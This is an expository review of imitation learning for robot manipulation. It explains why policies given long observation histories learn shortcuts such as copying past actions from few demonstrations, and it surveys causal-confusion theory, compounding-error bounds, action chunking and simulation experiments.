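# Why imitation policies with long histories learn shortcuts from few demonstrations and fail when the scene is disturbed

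## Imitation learning, observation histories and shortcuts

Imitation learning teaches a robot a task by example. A person performs the task many times, usually by steering the robot's arms remotely, while a computer records the camera images and arm movements. Each recording is called a demonstration. A learning algorithm then fits a function, called a policy, that maps what the robot observes to what it should do next. Robots have learned to fold shirts, slot batteries and assemble toys this way, often from a few hours of demonstrations or less. They can also fail in a characteristic way when something happens that is not in the demonstrations.

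In *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026), for example, a two-armed robot assembled a toy car in stages, one of which was fitting a yellow roof. Once the roof was on, a person took it off. The robot should then refit the roof, but a policy that fails this test may continue the assembly as if the roof were still there. Similarly, when the drill missed the roof screw without anyone interfering, several of the tested policies went on to the next stage.

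One explanation is that nobody removes the roof in an ordinary demonstration, so the next stage always follows the roof-fitting motion. A policy that receives its recent history as input can therefore predict the next stage from having just made that motion, and the car's current state adds nothing to the prediction. The motion is then a spurious feature, an input that predicts the demonstrator's action in the training data but did not cause it. An action chosen from a spurious feature is a shortcut action.

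### How a policy learns, and how it drifts

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. Each training example pairs an observation (camera images and the positions of the robot's joints) with the action the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers inside a neural network, until its predictions are close to those actions. The procedure does not represent why the demonstrator acted. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) argue in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that giving a cloned policy more information can therefore make it perform worse. They use the term "causal confusion" for the general case in which an imitator mistakes a correlate of an action for its cause.

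A rollout is one run of the trained policy on a robot or in a simulator. During a rollout, the policy's actions affect its next inputs. If the arm drifts a centimetre off course, the next image differs slightly from anything in the recordings, the next action is likely to be slightly worse, and the drift grows. This difference between the inputs in the demonstrations and those the policy meets when it acts is called covariate shift. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ errors over a task of $T$ steps. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first error, and the other from the number of later steps that this error can spoil. With 100 steps and one error per 10,000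 predictions, the policy would average one error per hundred runs if errors stayed isolated, but one per run in the worst case.

Many tasks require less precision than that. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports policies that still completed the task when their gripper closed on a brick more than a centimetre off centre, on average.

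Covariate shift is also why researchers evaluate policies in two ways. Open-loop evaluation compares a policy's predictions with recorded actions. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy act, so its actions affect what it observes next. The two can give conflicting results. On one simulated task with few demonstrations, Agarwal and colleagues found that longer histories reduced the prediction error on held-out recordings but also reduced the success rate.

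Modern policies usually predict several actions at once. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. If a chunk covers $k$ steps, the policy makes $k$ times fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound.

A diffusion policy produces such a chunk by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step, with the observations guiding each step. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. In most of its image-based tasks, the policy took in two frames, predicted 16 actions and carried out eight before taking in new images. The method is attractive because it can learn from people who do the same task in different ways. For example, a robot can go round a T-shaped block on the left or the right to push it,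 and a diffusion policy can represent both routes and commit to one in each rollout.

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a network already trained on images and text. Jiang and colleagues extended NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which joins such a network to a component that generates action chunks by removing noise.

### Why anyone wants history

All of these policies can run on a single image. That works until two moments that look alike call for different actions.

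Sometimes the robot's arm hides the part it is working on, and only an earlier frame shows where the part was. Counting tasks also require information from earlier frames. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a robot must move exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. The bowl already holds some marshmallows at the start, so its contents do not show how many handfuls the robot has added. In another task, the robot searches six drawers for a key, and a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the robot has already opened it.

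Stages of a longer task can also look alike. Chi and colleagues had robots ladle sauce onto pizza dough, and a comparison policy with a recurrent memory failed to lift the full ladle in 15 of 20 trials. They suspected that its memory was too short to distinguish dipping from lifting. Agarwal and colleagues tested two versions of a task in which a robot moves an object to the middle of the table, withdraws, and later returns the object to the side it came from. When the robot pushes a block, the pusher's position beside the block shows the direction of travel, and policies with short histories could complete the movements, though they had no way to remember the correct side. When the robot grips a brick, the outward and return trips look the same. A policy with four frames of history kept switching between parts of the task, and the jittery motion took the arm into positions where it could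 no longer grasp properly.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) give another reason for giving a policy its history in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. Demonstrators differ in speed and strategy, and a policy may need to know what it has already done to keep to the style it began with.

The obvious remedy is to give the policy more past observations. The policy then becomes $\pi(a_{t:t+l} \mid o_{t-k:t})$, which outputs a chunk of actions from time $t$ to $t+l$ given the observations from time $t-k$ to $t$. Its context length is the number of past time steps it receives. Naive history conditioning means feeding in these observations without selection, compression or an extra training objective.

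Adding memory to a policy does not guarantee success. *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) describes an eight-stage tidying task that takes about three minutes. A policy without memory never completed it, and neither did one of the two memory designs in the comparison.

### Why most policies went without it

Even so, most robot policies up to 2026 used only one or a few frames. Jiang and colleagues report that most vision-language-action models took only the current observation, and that others typically took two to eight consecutive observations. Diffusion policies usually took the current frame and one recent frame.

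Imitation policies have often used short histories mainly because longer ones seemed to hurt performance. Chi and colleagues found that image-based policies, particularly those with a convolutional network, got worse as they received more frames, and used two frames for most tasks. Policies that received exact object positions instead of images were insensitive to the number of frames. This hints that the problem comes more from what a policy can pick up from a stack of images than from memory itself. Later groups saw similar drops, and Torne and colleagues list several systems that used no history. Zhao and colleagues also considered causal confusion, and argued that action chunks could handle pauses in the recordings without the added risk of causal confusion from using a history.

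Training time was another reason to leave out past frames. In experiments by Mark and colleagues, using five past frames on the drawer search increased training time from about 10 hours to nearly 22. Many standard tests also do not need memory, so designers can drop it without lowering scores on those tests.

Recent work disputes this custom. Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of the poor reputation of history-conditioned policies to unsuitable network designs and to tests that used a single dataset size. Jiang and colleagues trained a policy on histories of 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes, and its performance improved with longer histories in pretraining. However, their design compresses the past into continually updated weights, so its success does not show that naive history conditioning works.

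### How small the datasets are

Single-task policies typically learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations and have over 100 million parameters, according to He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*. They point out that image generators of similar size train on billions of pictures. Other work bears out the range, roughly:

- Zhao and colleagues used 50 demonstrations for most tasks, about ten minutes of data. Their type of policy is smaller, at some 52 million parameters by the count in *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026).
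- Chi and colleagues used 136 demonstrations for pushing a real T-shaped block and 284 for folding a shirt.
- Agarwal and colleagues treat 24 to 160 demonstrations as the usual amount, depending on the task, for networks of 89 to 235 million parameters.
- Mark and colleagues used 200 to 250 for their main robot trials, and needed 600 to 900 in simulation.

Pretrained models change this less than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues collected five to eight hours of robot data for each assembly task, which is between 60 and 360 episodes, given the average episode length.

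Counting time steps makes the datasets look bigger than they are. Ten minutes at 50 readings a second gives 30,000 training examples, but neighbouring examples are nearly identical. For teaching a policy whether to check that the roof is on, the relevant number is how many demonstrations show the roof missing at that stage, which may be zero.

Using histories makes the shortage of training data worse. Coverage is how much of what a policy meets in use, whether situations or histories, appears in the training data. Mark and colleagues stress that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If each remembered frame could show any of ten situations, five frames would allow 100,000 sequences. Most would never occur, but a couple of hundred smooth demonstrations will still miss many that do, such as those with a failed grasp in the middle.

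### Three kinds of spurious feature

Past actions are the most studied kind of shortcut. A robot arm's next command is usually close to its last one, so a policy can predict the recordings well by repeating the last command. It doesn't need past commands as an input, because successive images show how the arm moved. Researchers call it the copycat problem when a policy infers its previous action from the history and repeats it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) cites de Haan and colleagues' observation that the most severe failures come from features that let a policy base its actions almost directly on its previous ones. Not every policy is prone to this problem. In tests by Torne and colleagues, diffusion policies' actions depended less on the preceding action than the demonstrators' actions did.

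Object placement is trickier, because where an object stands is often a good reason for an action. Placement becomes a spurious cue when the policy links it to something that only coincided with it in the demonstrations. Mark and colleagues had demonstrators put two lemons in a bowl, choosing freely from several scattered on a table. A network can memorise which lemons they chose, even though that choice has no bearing on how many are in the bowl.

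Policies can also learn shortcuts from other incidental features of the scene, even without observation histories. In a bookshelf task in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls mostly came with a white background. When tested against a white background, a diffusion policy often pulled horizontally regardless of whether another book lay on top, and it succeeded 44% of the time. Rebalancing the training data raised its success rate to 84%. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists viewpoint, background and lighting among the cues that pretrained models can also rely on.

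Policies can also learn habits in the recorded trajectories, such as pauses, timing and the order of stages. People steering a robot often stop for a moment, and a policy that predicts single actions can learn to stop and never restart. In block-pushing trials by Chi and colleagues, a comparison policy got stuck near the block in 8 of 20 runs, which they attributed partly to pauses left in the data. The order of stages can also mislead a policy. On the marshmallow task, a policy with a history sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper.

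These kinds of shortcut overlap in practice. A robot that ignores the missing roof might be prolonging its last movement or following the recorded order of stages, and an observer cannot tell which just by watching it fail.

### What the evidence has to settle

It is unclear whether history causes the failure or only worsens it. The bookshelf result shows that a policy can learn a shortcut from a cue visible in a single frame, and a policy that sees two frames can still cope with interference. When someone moved the block after Chi and colleagues' two-frame policy had finished pushing it, the robot turned back and corrected it, which no demonstration had shown. This was a separate test with no reported success rate. Adding one past frame to GR00T N1.7 lowered its score on the toy car task but raised the number of circuits it completed in another assembly task.

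The cleanest test changes only the history, but this is hard to do. In one common design, lengthening the history from 2 frames to 80 also increases the network from 89 million to 235 million parameters, so a drop in performance could come from the longer history, the larger network or both. Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis. De Haan and colleagues treat the problem as causal. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* argues that this conflates causality with covariate shift, and proposes measuring the shift and correcting for it directly.

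More data can help policies with long histories. On a mug-swapping task, Mark and colleagues found that naive history conditioning eventually caught up with their own method as demonstrations were added, and Agarwal and colleagues saw the gap between short and long histories shrink with more data. But the data also needs variety. If nobody ever takes the roof off, the roof-fitting motion remains as good a predictor as the roof itself, even after another thousand demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues added 30 minutes of recordings with such disturbances to the training data, and they think this is probably why every policy they tested recovered at least some of the time.

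## Why few demonstrations cannot rule out shortcuts

Behaviour cloning scores a policy only on how well it predicts recorded actions. If a rule based on the scene and a rule based on some side effect predict those actions equally well, they get the same score. Many such shortcuts fit a small dataset, and giving the policy a long history makes more of them possible.

### The cause and its correlates

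De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. At time $t$ the policy receives a state $X^t$ with many parts, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light and the dashboard when the policy drives a car. Some of these parts have arrows to the demonstrator's action $A^t$, and the rest are nuisance variables, which do not affect it. But the previous state and action, grouped as $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influence every part of the current state. Nuisance variables therefore contain information about what the demonstrator was just doing, which usually predicts the next action well.

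"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers who are braking mostly keep braking, so the light predicts braking well in the recordings, and a policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. That policy never starts braking for a pedestrian, because the light is off until it brakes. Covering the dashboard in the images would make the policy drive better, even though it would have less information.

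If each of the $n$ parts of the state may or may not be a cause of the driver's action, there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs, or over a million for 20 parts. An experiment could decide between them. For example, someone could switch the brake light on by hand and watch whether the driver brakes. This would measure $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$, the driver's response when someone sets the state from outside. Cloning instead estimates $p(A^t \mid X^t)$ from ordinary driving, where the light and the braking nearly always occur together. The difference matters once the policy drives, because the light then responds to the policy's braking rather than to the braking of a person who has seen the pedestrian.

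*Feedback in Imitation Learning* disputes the causal explanation. It argues that the previous state and action are in the recordings, so nothing is hidden and the two probabilities should be equal. With unlimited demonstrations that visit every state, cloning would recover the demonstrator's behaviour. On this view, the policy fails because the data are finite or because the policy cannot represent what the demonstrator does. For a robot with 50 demonstrations, the two explanations predict much the same failure. They differ on what more data would do, though *Feedback in Imitation Learning* agrees that an unobserved cause would hurt the policy however many demonstrations it had.

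*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a related problem that a longer history does not remove. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, and in the recordings it can correlate with the action without causing it. A network that receives the raw history also receives the collider, and training does not discourage the network from using it, because it helps predict the recorded actions.

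### Copying the last action

Suppose a demonstrator switches between two actions once every 50 steps. A rule that repeats the last action is wrong on only 2% of steps, so it beats a policy that reads the scene and errs on 5%. When the rule chooses the actions itself, though, it never switches. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car waiting at a red light. Repeating the previous action predicts every step of the recording except the one at which the driver moves off, but a car that followed this rule would never leave the light.

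A policy that uses both the last action and the scene reading can still score best in training by repeating the last action. Suppose the demonstrator changes action on 2% of steps and the scene reading is wrong on 5%. The reading correctly indicates a change on 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9% of steps and wrongly indicates one on 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%. When it indicates a change, one is due only 28% of the time, so the best single guess is still to repeat the last action. If the reading errors are independent, overriding the last action improves the training score only when the scene reading is wrong on fewer than 2% of steps, which is less often than the demonstrator changes action.

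A policy that samples from the possible actions, as a diffusion policy does, would do better than one that always outputs its best guess. It would make the change within about four steps on average, but it would also make a wrong change roughly once every 70 steps. This may partly explain why Torne and colleagues found little copying in diffusion policies. However, sampling again doesn't help a policy that misreads the same scene in the same way at every step.

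Testing on held-out recordings does not expose the copying rule, because it scores 98% on those too. More demonstrations of the same kind do not change that score, and help only by making the policy's reading of the scene more accurate. Wen and colleagues propose two conditions for the copycat problem: successive actions must be strongly correlated, and the past action must be easy to recover from the observations. The first condition depends partly on the sampling rate, which is an engineering choice. If the demonstrator changes action once a second, copying the previous action is correct 98% of the time at 50 readings a second but only 80% of the time at five.

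### Coincidences in a small sample

Copying exploits a real regularity in how people move. Other spurious features are accidents of a small sample. Suppose each of $N$ demonstrations contains one choice between left and right, and the policy's input has $d$ yes/no features, such as whether a cup stands near the edge of the table. Treat each feature as a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with the choice. A given feature matches the choice in every demonstration with probability $2^{-N}$, and is its exact opposite with the same probability. Either would serve as a perfect predictor, so the expected number of perfect predictors is

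$$d \times 2^{1-N}.$$

With 10 demonstrations and 500 features in a single frame, about one feature fits perfectly by chance. Twenty such frames contain 10,000 features, and about 20 of them fit by chance. With 20 demonstrations, the expected number of chance fits in those 20 frames drops to about 0.02. Consecutive real frames share most of their content, so the effective number of features is lower than 10,000 and fewer fit by chance.

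Each additional demonstration halves the number of coincidental matches, so if features are considered individually, four or five more demonstrations are enough to offset going from one frame to 20. But networks also combine features. Whether two features agree is itself a yes/no feature, and 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs. Even with 20 demonstrations, about 95 of those pairs would match the choice perfectly.

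Shortcuts are even harder to rule out when the demonstrator's choices are lopsided. If the demonstrator goes left nine times in ten, and a feature is independently present nine times in ten, the two agree in 82% of demonstrations on average, and the probability that they agree in all of a set of ten is 14%. Five hundred such features would give about 69 perfect predictors, compared with one for fair coins. If the demonstrator always does the same thing, as with the toy car's roof, every feature that never varies is a perfect predictor.

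A policy won't necessarily use a coincidence, because the true cause also predicts the choice perfectly. The count doesn't determine which of the two the policy will learn, which depends on the network and the features it picks up most readily. Two policies trained on the same recordings could use different predictors and still have identical scores.

### The number of possible histories

A small set of demonstrations can also leave most possible histories unseen. If each of $T$ stages can go in $m$ ways (a clean grasp, a second attempt, a slip), there are $m^T$ histories. With eight stages and three variants per stage, there are 6,561 histories, and 200 demonstrations can cover at most about 3% of them. A policy that needs only the current stage and its variant has to handle 24 cases.

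Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, prove that for some demonstrators this exponential growth is unavoidable. Their environment has $S$ states and runs for $H$ steps, and the demonstrator's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Even with $(S-1)^{H-1} - 1$ recorded runs (2,186 for four states and eight steps) and full knowledge of how the environment works, any learning algorithm produces a policy whose distribution over runs differs from the demonstrator's by at least $1/e$ on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. In the proof, the demonstrator does the same thing at every step but the last, then picks an action that can vary arbitrarily from one history to the next, so seeing its choice after one history doesn't help predict its choice after another.

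Few real tasks require remembering the whole history. Someone adding two spoons of sugar to coffee only has to remember how many they have added so far, not the arm movements involved. Lazzati and Metelli get around their own bound in a similar way. Their policy receives the current state, the step number and a running total of reward, with the total rounded to the nearest multiple of some $\theta$. The number of possible totals then grows in proportion to $H/\theta$, and the resulting error in the distribution of total reward is at most $H\theta$. Mark and colleagues apply the same idea to robots by using selected key frames. In both methods the designer decides what is worth remembering, whereas with naive history conditioning the network has to learn this from the same few demonstrations.

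### Errors that enter the history

An unreliable rule does little harm while the policy stays on the demonstrator's path. But the policy's own errors take it off that path, and a history keeps those errors in its input. If the arm makes one odd movement and recovers, a single-frame policy receives one odd input, while a policy with a context length of 20 receives 20, because the odd frame stays in its history for 20 steps.

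Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, first derived the bound introduced earlier, by which errors can add up to at most $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that shows how errors from copying can grow at this rate. A model learns to predict the next value in a sequence from the previous correct value, with error rate $\epsilon$. In use, it receives its own last output instead. With two possible values, one error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it. The output at step $t$ is therefore wrong with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\right)$, and summing this over all $T$ steps gives the expected number of mistakes.

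For an error rate of 2% and 100 steps this comes to about 38 mistakes. With correct inputs there would have been two.

The bound improves to $uT\epsilon$ if the policy's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches itself. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the demonstrator can recover in a few steps, and can be as large as $T$ when a mistake spoils the rest of the task. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, which aims for this bound by having the demonstrator label states that the policy has visited.

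*Feedback in Imitation Learning* divides problems into three regimes of covariate shift, according to whether the policy can represent the demonstrator's behaviour and to the size of $C$, the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the demonstrator did.

| Regime | Can the policy represent the demonstrator? | Do the demonstrations reach the policy's states? | Extra cost of cloning |
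|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls towards zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if rarely ($C$ is finite) | At most $\min(TCu\epsilon,\ T^2\epsilon)$ |
| Hard | No | No ($C$ is infinite) | Can grow as $T^2\epsilon$ |

With 100 steps, one error per 10,000 predictions, $u = 1$ and $C = 5$, the bound is 0.05 errors per run in the Goldilocks regime and 1 in the hard regime. In the Goldilocks regime, a simulator can correct the remaining shift without new demonstrations.

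A large network trained on 50 demonstrations does not fit neatly into any of these rows. It can probably represent the demonstrator, but the easy regime's guarantee assumes unlimited data. If whole histories count as states, $C$ becomes infinite as soon as the policy produces a sequence that no demonstrator could have produced. The bounds also don't cover a person taking the roof off, because they compare the policy with the demonstrator in the same environment, and removing the roof changes the environment. Even a policy that makes no errors on the demonstrator's states could do anything once the roof is gone.

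Later theory shows that quadratic growth is not inherent in cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume that the set of policies $\Pi$ that training can choose from contains the demonstrator's own, and that the same policy applies at every step. Training minimises log loss, which penalises a policy for giving the recorded action a low probability. For a deterministic demonstrator and $n$ demonstrations, the policy then falls short by about

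$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task does not appear separately. By contrast, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes in its review of the theory that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case for tabular policies, which have a separate entry for each state.

History length still affects the bound through $|\Pi|$. If a policy can give a separate yes or no for each of the 6,561 histories above, there are $2^{6561}$ possible policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 4,550. Dividing by 200 demonstrations gives a bound of 23 times the maximum reward, which guarantees nothing. For the simpler policy, with its 24 cases, the logarithm is about 17 and the bound is 8% of the maximum. The bound can therefore stay small on long tasks if the policy's memory is compact.

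Imitation is in one respect harder for robot arms, because their actions are continuous and no policy reproduces a real number exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out on their own. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two different environments, and a policy that imitates well enough in both will destabilise one of them. The result covers only smooth policies that act on the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. A policy that uses its history can avoid the exponential growth, as can one that executes action chunks, so the theory partly supports using history. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations also prevent this growth,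 even for plain cloning.

### When the policy's own actions count as evidence

A different problem arises when the demonstrator acts on information that the policy cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recordings the opened box always contains the prize. A sequence model trained on these recordings has to pick a box at random, but it then predicts the prize with certainty, when the correct probability is one half. The paper calls this self-delusion.

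The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model then observes. Ordinary conditioning gives

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The middle factor is the evidence that a well-informed demonstrator's choice of action would provide. It should be absent when the model chose the action itself.

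Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study the same error over a long run. The learner repeatedly pulls one of five levers, only one of which is correct, and gets noisy feedback on each pull. Suppose the demonstrator pulled the correct lever 90% of the time and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. The learner's first pull is random, and the feedback is negative. If the learner uses only the feedback, the probability that this lever is correct drops from 20% to 10%. If it also treats its own pull as though the demonstrator had made it, the probability rises to 79%, because a demonstrator would rarely pull a wrong lever. The learner will therefore probably pull it again, and each further pull raises the probability even if the feedback is negative. In one setting that Swamy and colleagues tested, the cloned learner repeated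 its first choice indefinitely and was right one time in five, even after 2,000 steps.

More demonstrations would not have helped these learners, which already had the exact probabilities, but clearer feedback can. If the feedback were wrong only 1% of the time in the example above, the probability would fall to 8% after the first failure, and the learner would move on. Swamy and colleagues found cases where a slight change in the noise separated success from failure. Cloning also worked over a wider range when the demonstrator made more mistakes, because the demonstrator's choices then carried less evidence. Their bound for cloning adds up the errors over the whole run, including the early ones that a learner can hardly avoid before it has worked out the hidden fact. For methods that let the learner act during training, only the long-run error rate matters.

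Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion is limited when observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact, so how much it affects a robot depends on what its camera shows. A missing roof is visible, so a policy that ignores it has some other problem. The number of handfuls already in the marshmallow bowl is not visible. In the demonstrations, a scooping motion nearly always delivered marshmallows, but a policy that counts scooping motions will also count the ones that came up empty.

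### What a better design or more data can change

Copying the last action is less accurate when a policy predicts chunks of actions. In the example where the action changes every 50 steps, copying is right on 98% of single steps, but on only 83% of the steps in a 16-step chunk. With chunks, a policy can therefore reduce its error much more by detecting signs in the scene that a change is coming, as long as such signs appear that far ahead.

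Chunks also help with drift, though perhaps not for the usual reason. Acting on an older observation helps because it dates from before the latest errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) compares chunks with delayed policies, which choose one action at a time from an observation $k$ steps old. When the environment responds smoothly, a single-step policy's errors can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps, while the bound for both chunked and delayed policies is $(k+1)^{H/k}$. With $H = 20$ and $k = 10$, $2^H$ is about a million and $(k+1)^{H/k}$ is 121. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, single-step policies succeeded 69% of the time, chunked ones 89% and delayed ones 94%.

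Delay was not always enough. On a difficult tool-hanging task, delayed policies succeeded 52% of the time and chunked ones 75%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the gap to how chunked policies learn. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages, so it behaves like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel. Picking the delay at random at each step raised success to 72%. They also report that policies given the full history usually did much worse than delayed ones. They believe the cause is the exponential number of possible histories, but their experiments did not isolate it.

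*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from control theory. Action chunks and deliberately varied demonstrations each prevent errors from growing exponentially, under different conditions on the system's stability. The two are not interchangeable when the scene is disturbed, because a robot partway through a chunk does not respond to a missing roof until the chunk ends, and chunking does not make up for a lack of demonstrations in which the roof is refitted.

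One recent result suggests that the content of the history sometimes matters little. *MOON* (2026) studied navigation policies that follow written instructions and found that their stored frames did harm after a wrong turn. Most of the harm remained when copies of the current frame, or plain noise, replaced the stored frames. The policies cannot have been copying their past movements from noise. But normal training data contains nothing like a run of identical frames, so poor coverage could still explain the result.

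Whether demonstrations discourage a shortcut depends on how often the shortcut gives the wrong action in them. Suppose that in one demonstration in 100, the roof is missing just after the robot has fitted it. A policy that always moves on to the next stage after fitting the roof is then right 99% of the time. As in the copying example, checking the roof improves the training score only if the policy misjudges whether it is there less than 1% of the time. If the roof were missing in a third of the demonstrations, checking would improve the score even for a policy that misjudged it 30% of the time.

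## Simulation experiments on copying past actions

Copying the last action is the easiest shortcut to study because researchers using a simulator can add the previous action to a policy's inputs, measure how much the policy depends on it, or remove it. Between 2019 and 2023, such experiments mostly found that cloned policies copied past actions too much. In 2025, Torne and colleagues found that diffusion policies with long histories copied them too little.

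### Showing the policy its previous action

De Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Hopper is a one-legged robot, and the other three tasks are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The researchers added the previous action to the policy's numerical inputs for MountainCar and Hopper, and drew it on the screen as a small digit for the games. The comparison policies had the same network and demonstrations, but received random noise instead of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and no digit in the games.

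All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison policies, which did not see the previous action, earned rewards close to the demonstrator's when they acted. Policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, adding the digit that showed the previous action lowered both the prediction error on held-out recordings and the reward. Only the added input differed between the two groups, so it must have caused the lower reward.

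Statistics on the recordings could not identify the previous action as the nuisance input. In MountainCar, the car's two state variables, which are the real causes of the demonstrator's action, carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about it. The previous action carried 0.65 bits, so it ranked above one of the real causes. A common test for causes in recorded data checks whether an input still carries information once the previous state and action are known. Under this test, all three inputs dropped below 0.03 bits, with the previous action slightly ahead of the other two. The test fails because the simulated car moves deterministically. Its previous state and action determine its current state, so the current state adds no information, even though the demonstrator acts on it.

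De Haan and colleagues therefore used targeted interventions, which means letting candidate policies act and seeing which ones do well. They first trained a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs. During training, a random mask $G$ of ones and zeros blanks out some of the inputs $X$, and the network also receives the mask:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\ G]),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each input by its one or zero. The trained network thus contains one policy for every possible causal graph. To choose among them, the method picks a mask, lets that policy play an episode and records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and masks with a higher predicted reward come up more often in later episodes. The regression treats the inputs as separate contributions, which spares the method from trying every mask.

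On MountainCar and Hopper, this search found the correct inputs and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. In a second version, the demonstrator says what to do in the states where differently masked policies disagree most. This version also helped on both tasks and needed far fewer labelled states than DAgger, which used hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

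Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy in the simulator until its rollouts resemble the demonstrations, did about equally well on Hopper with and without the planted action, and took about 1,500 episodes. All of these methods use information about what happens when the policy itself acts, which plain cloning lacks.

The policies for the games were harder to fix. The search needs a short list of inputs that each describe one thing, so the researchers first trained a network to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The search then matched the comparison policy on Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confused policy in Enduro, but asking the demonstrator did not help in any of the games. Mixing the inputs together also weakened the method on MountainCar. A robot with several cameras has no such list of inputs, so it is unclear how to apply the method to one.

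### What a planted cue can establish

When researchers plant a cue, they know which input is the nuisance, which is unclear in ordinary recordings. They can therefore attribute the lost reward to that cue and check whether a remedy has discarded it. De Haan and colleagues made this check in Pong by replacing every part of the compressed screen that their method had labelled a nuisance. Only the planted digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

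But a planted cue is much easier to use than most natural ones, because the digit is always correct and always in the same place. In a real recording, information about past movement is spread over several images and mixed with information the policy needs. The comparison policies in the games also received two successive frames, from which a network can often work out the last move, yet in Pong they still approached the demonstrator's reward given enough demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that a clean copy of the last action can ruin a policy, but not that an ordinary history will. De Haan and colleagues describe their test settings as synthetic.

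Some natural images contain a cue that is nearly as convenient. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a policy trained by imitation to play a video game that displays the running score on screen. The policy averaged 3.1 points on the ordinary screen and −15.6 when the researchers covered the score, so it depended on a number that should not affect play. A policy trained with the score covered averaged 15.9 on the ordinary screen. The researchers did not plant this cue, but it is still a symbol at a fixed position.

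Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, planted cues whose reliability changed between training and testing. Their method splits each observation into a part shared by all training environments and a part specific to one. A classifier is trained to identify the environment from the shared part, while the shared part is trained to make the classifier fail. The policy uses only the shared part. In hospital records of decisions to put patients on a ventilator, the planted cue agreed with the doctors 10% and 20% of the time in the two training sets, and 80% of the time in the test set. The method matched the doctors' decisions 85.5% of the time, compared with 78.3% for plain cloning.

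This test was open-loop, and the cue was not a past action. The method also needs at least two sets of demonstrations, with the cue behaving differently in each. A laboratory that records 50 demonstrations at one table with one operator may not have two such sets.

### Copying without a planted cue

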